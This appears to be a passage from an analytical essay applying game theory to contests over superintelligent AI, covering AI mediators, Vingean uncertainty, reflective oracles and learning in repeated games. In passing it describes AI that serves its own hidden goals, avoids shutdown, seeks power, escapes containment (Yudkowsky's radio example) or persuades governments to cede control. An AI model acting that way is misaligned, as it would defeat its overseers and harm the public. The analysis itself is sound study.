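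Each party's own AI could study the possible plans and advise its owner, and a simple program that both parties understood could carry out the plan they chose. This would work for the game of chicken, but a machine that governed for decades would need to make judgements that nobody could write down in advance. The more intelligent it was, the harder it would be for the owners to tell whether it was serving them or using both of them.

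### Tests with people

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which the company tested on 5,734 UK residents in 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). One language model drafts statements that a group might agree on, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The members criticise the resulting statement, and the system revises it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the discussions also left groups less divided, and the revised statements represented majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers.

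Giving each person equal weight is natural for citizens of one country, but nuclear powers would be unlikely to accept it. The participants also only had to endorse a statement and did not have to give anything up, and nobody could gain by pretending to agree.

Hale and Gratch (2026) studied a more hostile situation in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. In their experiment, 164 people each played the seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey, with GPT-4o as the angry buyer. The two sides disagreed about a refund, apologies and the bad reviews they had posted of each other. Some pairs had a GPT-5 mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none.

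| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that AI mediators produce more agreements. The AI did reduce negative emotion in the sellers' messages, from 0.24 before it spoke to 0.18 afterwards on a scale from 0 to 1, while human mediators had no significant effect. The AI also suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. It seemed to help the two sides find better deals when they cared about different issues, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

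Hale and Gratch largely removed the problem of private information by letting both kinds of mediator see how much each side said it cared about every issue. Sellers could earn at most an extra $3 from a deal. A government that might lose its independence would have far more reason to hide its priorities, and calming its negotiators would do little to change its interests.

People could also send AIs to negotiate for them. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which participants wrote and refined instructions for language models that then bargained on their behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) explores AI representatives for public deliberation because the attention people can give limits how far AI mediation can scale. With only a mediator, people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Representatives remove that limit, but each person must then trust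 a representative as well as the mediator.

Success in simple tests may not carry over to harder ones. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) put nine types of automated negotiator in a market where they competed for scarce customers. One trained only on two-party negotiations made far fewer deals once it had rivals. A version trained against rivals avoided that problem but failed because the data it received in use didn't match its training data. Running the whole tournament revealed this fault, which a two-party test would have missed. States choosing a mediator for superintelligent AI could run many such simulations, but they could not test it in the real contest beforehand.

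## Predicting players more intelligent than the analyst

The models and simulations in the previous sections represent players who may one day be far more intelligent than the people who built the models. Chess illustrates what anyone can know about such a player in advance.

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have predicted all its moves. If they could, they would have played as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, states that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in a domain too complicated for perfect play. The principle is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a mind more intelligent than his own. The editor, John Campbell, told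 him that no one could write it.

### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact moves, but they knew that it would try to win and had good reason to think it would beat almost anyone. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of ignorance about a smarter agent's moves and confidence about the result. As a chess program improves, an observer gets worse at guessing its next move and more certain that it will win.

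An observer writes down how likely Deep Blue would be to make each legal move in a position, and a hypothetical second program, RandomBlue, picks its move at random with those probabilities. They repeat this before each of RandomBlue's moves. In any given position, the observer has the same expectations about both programs' next move, but should expect Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose.

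Suppose that on every turn two moves look equally good to the observer, but one of them loses the game. The observer gives each move a 50% chance, whether Deep Blue or RandomBlue is playing. Deep Blue nearly always finds the sound move. RandomBlue finds it half the time, so its chance of surviving forty such turns is about one in a trillion. The observer can give both programs the same move probabilities and still expect very different results only because working out where each move leads would take too much calculation. With unlimited computing power, the observer would know which move was sound and would expect Deep Blue to make it.

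A strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, but one by Deep Blue is probably based on something the observer missed. A government that sees a rival's superintelligent AI do something apparently pointless should therefore suspect a plan. This suspicion is reasonable, but it could make a standoff more dangerous, because the government would also see plans in harmless oddities.

A reader of the Arbital entry objected that we could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program on paper. The principle allows this, since it only rules out prediction "without machine aid". But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. A controller with a copy of its rival's AI and enough chips could predict that AI much faster by running the copy, as long as the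 AI wasn't doing the same in return.

Vinge's principle also applies to AIs. Arbital points out that an agent that builds a more intelligent successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. Likewise, the AIs that design Consensus-1 in the AI Futures Project's scenarios can check the goals it is built to pursue, but not each of its future moves.

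### A move nobody listed

Being confident about results helps only a little in finding an equilibrium, because an equilibrium depends on the moves. To prove that a combination of moves is an equilibrium, an analyst needs a complete list of the available moves.

Take the trust game with *t* = 2, in which mutual pausing is an equilibrium. Suppose that A's AI finds a third move, which nobody had thought of, and which pays 5 if B pauses. A's payoffs are then:

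| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 2 | 1 |
| A makes the new move | 5 | ? |

Mutual pausing is no longer an equilibrium, because A would rather have 5 than 3. Whether mutual racing is still an equilibrium depends on the missing number. If only A knows about the move, B will keep pausing because it believes nothing has changed.

The new move might be impossible to recognise even from a description. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) gives the example of a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would look like nonsense to them because the facts that explain why it works were still unknown. Similarly, a government might have a complete description of a rival's new weapon and see no reason to worry.

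The move can affect B's choice even if B doesn't know what it is. Suppose B thinks there is a chance *u* that A has found such a move, and expects A to pause otherwise. If A uses the move, B gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. B should pause only if *u* is at most one half, or about 9% if *t* is 2.9. These are the same limits as for the fear that A will race, so a vague suspicion of an unknown move can end a pause just as easily.

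New moves can also help by making new equilibria possible. For example, an AI might invent a method of inspection that makes it an equilibrium for both sides to pause and inspect each other. But a new move can't turn an old combination of moves into an equilibrium. At *t* = 4, mutual pausing isn't an equilibrium because each side would rather race, and discovering other moves won't change that as long as those payoffs stay the same. Not knowing every possible move therefore weakens claims that an arrangement is stable more than claims that it is unstable.

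Plan A relies on an estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and one unexpectedly cheap training method might overturn that estimate. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem is more robust because it covers every method of bargaining, including those nobody has thought of. The guarantees for programs that read each other's code fall in between. CliqueBot is safe against every program an opponent could submit, but this guarantee doesn't cover an opponent who finds a way to act other than submitting a program.

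If the rules of a game are completely known and one side's gain is the other's loss, the result that perfect play guarantees does not depend on how intelligent the opponent is. Perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, so no superintelligence will ever beat the program Chinook on the board. Most people can avoid losing at tic-tac-toe for the same reason. But Yudkowsky warns that every such game takes place in a much more complicated world. A computer losing at tic-tac-toe might turn some of its circuits into a radio, reach the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

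An analyst can also expect a capable player to take an obvious gain. If people can see how a superintelligent AI could get a payoff of 3 in some situation, it will probably get at least 3, provided the payoff reflects its actual goals. This gives the forecast a lower bound but no upper bound, and the lack of an upper bound broke the equilibrium in the trust game.

### Can rational players learn to predict each other?

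Players in a contest over superintelligence would also have to predict each other, which can be hard even if they are equally intelligent. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. An inspector searching for a hidden data centre and the people hiding it play much the same game.

The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) asked whether rational players could learn to play it, or at least to predict each other, without knowing exactly what the other wanted. In their example, the prizes are ice cream, milk shakes, Coke or chips instead of money, depending on which sides the coins show, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one.

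A perfectly rational player chooses at random only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. That requires its forecast of the opponent to equal one particular value, such as a 48.3017...% chance of heads, which depends on its own tastes. After ten rounds there are finitely many possible histories, and so finitely many forecasts it could have reached. Its tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the probability that any of those forecasts exactly equals the required value is zero. Each player therefore chooses heads or tails with certainty. But if one player could predict the other's choice, it would exploit it, and the other player's prediction would then be wrong. So in every round, at least one of them must be predicting badly.

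That version of the argument covers players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young proved that it also holds for players who plan ahead, whatever they believe at the start and however they learn. With probability one, someone never learns to predict, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium. The theorem assumes that:

- the game is close to a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium has both players randomising over all their moves;
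- small random differences in payoffs, which each player knows only for itself, are fixed before play begins;
- the players are perfectly rational;
- they learn about each other only by observing what they do.

This result holds however intelligent the players are, but it may not hold under different assumptions. Players who could read each other's code or payoffs could learn from more than past moves. A player willing to accept a tiny loss could also randomise when heads and tails were nearly equal in value. The theorem doesn't apply to a trust game with small uncertainties about payoffs, because that game's main equilibria don't require anyone to randomise.

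An outside observer may also find the players more predictable than they find each other. Foster and Young describe players in games like matching pennies who each assume that the opponent will keep choosing heads as often as it has so far, and pick the best reply. The long-run frequencies of their choices approach the equilibrium even though their individual forecasts stay poor. An analyst might therefore predict how often a superintelligent inspector would visit each site without knowing where it would go tomorrow.

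### Ideal players who share an oracle

Unlimited computing power doesn't solve the problem either. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers two programs, A and B, that know each other's code and play matching pennies without randomising. A wins if the pennies match and B wins if they differ. If each program simulates the other, neither ever finishes. If both could predict correctly, B would show tails whenever A was going to show heads, but A would know this and show tails too, and so on.

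Their solution is an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query it about whether another program has more than a certain probability of producing a given output, even if that other program also consults the oracle. If the probability exactly equals the one in the query, the oracle may answer at random. This avoids a paradox when a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself more likely output 1 or 0, and then does the opposite. The oracle gives each answer half the time, so the program outputs each number with probability one half, which is the case where random answers are allowed.

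Fallenstein and colleagues proved that players who use the same reflective oracle to choose their best moves always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for any Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that leads to it. In the trust game, players will both pause under one shared oracle and both race under another. The problem of equilibrium selection therefore remains, because the choice of oracle determines which equilibrium they play.

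These players know the game and can work out what the others will do. Explaining how players would reach an equilibrium is harder if they have to learn each other's strategies. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that rational players in a repeated game will approach an equilibrium if each gives some probability, however small, to what the others actually do. They called this small probability a grain of truth.

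It is hard to guarantee that every player's beliefs include what the others really do. Suppose that players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma consider only strategies of the form "cooperate until round *n* or until the other defects, then defect forever". The best reply to any mixture of these is another strategy of the same form, so every player's beliefs can include the others' real strategies. But as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, adding tit for tat to the list breaks this property, because the best reply may then be a strategy that isn't on the list. A player that learns by updating probabilities usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is learning about, and two players learning about each other can't both meet that requirement.

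Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a much larger set of strategies with a grain of truth, one that includes everything an ordinary computer program could do. They also dropped the assumption that players know the game. A player who doesn't know the game may never try an action that it thinks might do permanent damage, and so may never discover that the action was harmless. To avoid this problem, they used Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a theory of the world at random, in proportion to how likely it seems, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. Players who do this come ever closer to a Nash equilibrium.

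In a contest over superintelligence, a player using this method would occasionally act on an unlikely theory, for example that its rival won't retaliate, and might do irreversible damage. The equilibrium may also be bad. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that two players using Thompson sampling may never cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because constant defection is also an equilibrium.

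*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest version of this work. It proves that players who know the game but not each other's strategies will also approach an equilibrium, without having to experiment. This doesn't contradict Foster and Young, because the payoffs can't vary by arbitrary amounts and the oracle is flexible enough to make two moves exactly equal in value, which lets players randomise between them and still be perfectly rational.

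A computer can approximate some reflective oracles as closely as anyone likes, but nobody can tell at any stage how close the approximation is. All the players also have to use the same oracle, which is a bigger problem. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify in the real world, although they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. They also think people should model one another as having roughly comparable computing power. Neither condition is likely to hold between a government and a superintelligent AI, or between two AIs when one is far ahead.

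In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues question whether such players would be in a Nash equilibrium at all. Their idealised agents try to predict their own actions along with everything else, so an agent that resembles its opponent can treat its own choice as evidence of its opponent's. Two identical agents in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate because each expects the other to make the same choice as itself.

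The agents don't have to be identical. In the prisoner's dilemma with *t* = 4, suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *p* if the agent cooperates and *r* if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 1 + 3*r*, so the agent should cooperate if *p* exceeds *r* by more than 1/3. Two countries whose AIs derive from the same stolen model might meet that condition without showing each other any code.

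This depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, evidential decision theory, under which an agent picks the action that would be the best news about the world. Under the more orthodox causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action would bring about, so it defects even against a copy of itself. An analyst would therefore need to know both what a superintelligent player wants and how it makes decisions to work out which combinations of moves would last.

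### A proof that superhuman AI is impossible

Ismail (2024), in *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence*, argues that a general AI should achieve superhuman performance even in games where nobody clearly wins or loses. According to King's College London's summary, *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024), four assumptions can't all be true: the machine is superhuman, and a person is rational, has access to the machine's strategy, and is unpredictable to the machine. Any three of these assumptions are consistent.

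The centipede game shows how such a contradiction can arise. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let it continue.

| Step | Who may stop | Payoff to the player who stops | Payoff to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First player | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Second player | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | First player | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | Second player | 5 | 3 |

If nobody stops, the first player gets 6 and the second gets 4. The second player would therefore stop at step 4 to get 5 instead. Knowing this, the first player would stop at step 3, and the same reasoning leads back to step 1. Perfectly rational players who expect each other to reason this way stop immediately, although both would do better by continuing to the end. In experiments with long games of this kind, most people don't stop at the first step.

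The game has no winner, so "superhuman" needs a definition. A person and a machine could play two games, swapping roles, and compare their total payoffs. Suppose the person can read the machine's plan. If the machine plans to stop at step 3, the person stops at step 2 and gets 3 against the machine's 1. If it plans to stop at step 4, the person stops at step 3 and gets 4 against 2. The machine can tie the match by stopping immediately whenever it moves first, but with any other fixed plan it loses by 4 points. The argument requires that the machine can't predict the person, because otherwise it could stop one step before the person does.

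The result changes if the machine randomises. Suppose that when it moves first, it lets the game continue at step 1 and then stops at step 3 with a 60% chance. When it moves second, it stops at step 2 with a 60% chance and otherwise at step 4. A person who knows these odds and wants the highest payoff will let both games continue past their first chance to stop. The person then averages 5.4 over the match and the machine 6.2. If the person instead stopped at the first chance in both games, they would win the match 5 to 1 but earn less. Whether the machine is superhuman therefore depends on whether the aim is to earn a lot or to earn more than the opponent.

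The requirement that an AI outperform people in every game is also much stricter than necessary for the contest over control. An AI that can only draw against a competent tic-tac-toe player could still design better weapons than any human team and persuade governments to hand over power.

The argument depends even more on the assumption that a person can read the machine's strategy. Anyone who knows what a machine would do in every position can copy it. If both sides use the same strategies in both roles, their expected totals are equal, whatever the game. A person with that much access is therefore at least as good as the machine, as in the argument about Deep Blue. If someone builds a superhuman AI, it will most likely be superhuman because nobody can work out its strategy in time to use it.

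Ismail recommends that governments control AI's access to certain human data, to keep people unpredictable, and give selected researchers access to work on superhuman machines. Both measures might be useful, but a researcher with a complete copy of an AI's weights can still be unable to predict what it would do at step 3.

### How far incentives can take us

Vinge thought that once greater-than-human intelligence was created, extrapolation would fail and the world would pass beyond our understanding. If so, drawing payoff tables for superintelligent players would be a waste of time. The opposite view is that incentives constrain any agent that pursues goals, however clever, so the tables apply to superintelligences at least as well as to people.

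An analyst can predict some things about more intelligent players without knowing their particular moves. If we found a giant alien machine, we might recognise that its cables carried electricity efficiently, and infer that someone intelligent had built it, without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, we can expect AIs with very different goals to seek computing power and energy, and to avoid being shut down before they achieve them.

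But the case for incentives works best when one player is much stronger than the rest. We can confidently predict that Deep Blue will beat a novice. If two copies of Deep Blue play each other, we can't predict the moves or the winner, only that neither copy will give away its queen for nothing. A contest among several superintelligent AIs would be more like the match between the two copies.

The analyst can expect each player to take obvious gains, but the players may still miss gains they could share, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. More intelligent players would have good reason to look for a way to bind themselves to cooperate. The analyst can predict that they will look, but not whether they will find one.

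How well we can predict players from their incentives also depends on how well we know what they want. As long as people control superintelligent AI, we have some idea of this, because presidents and chief executives have familiar ambitions and fears. The AI could still surprise us with the moves it finds to serve those ambitions. If it pursued its own goals, which even its makers might not know, an analyst would have to guess the payoffs as well as the moves.
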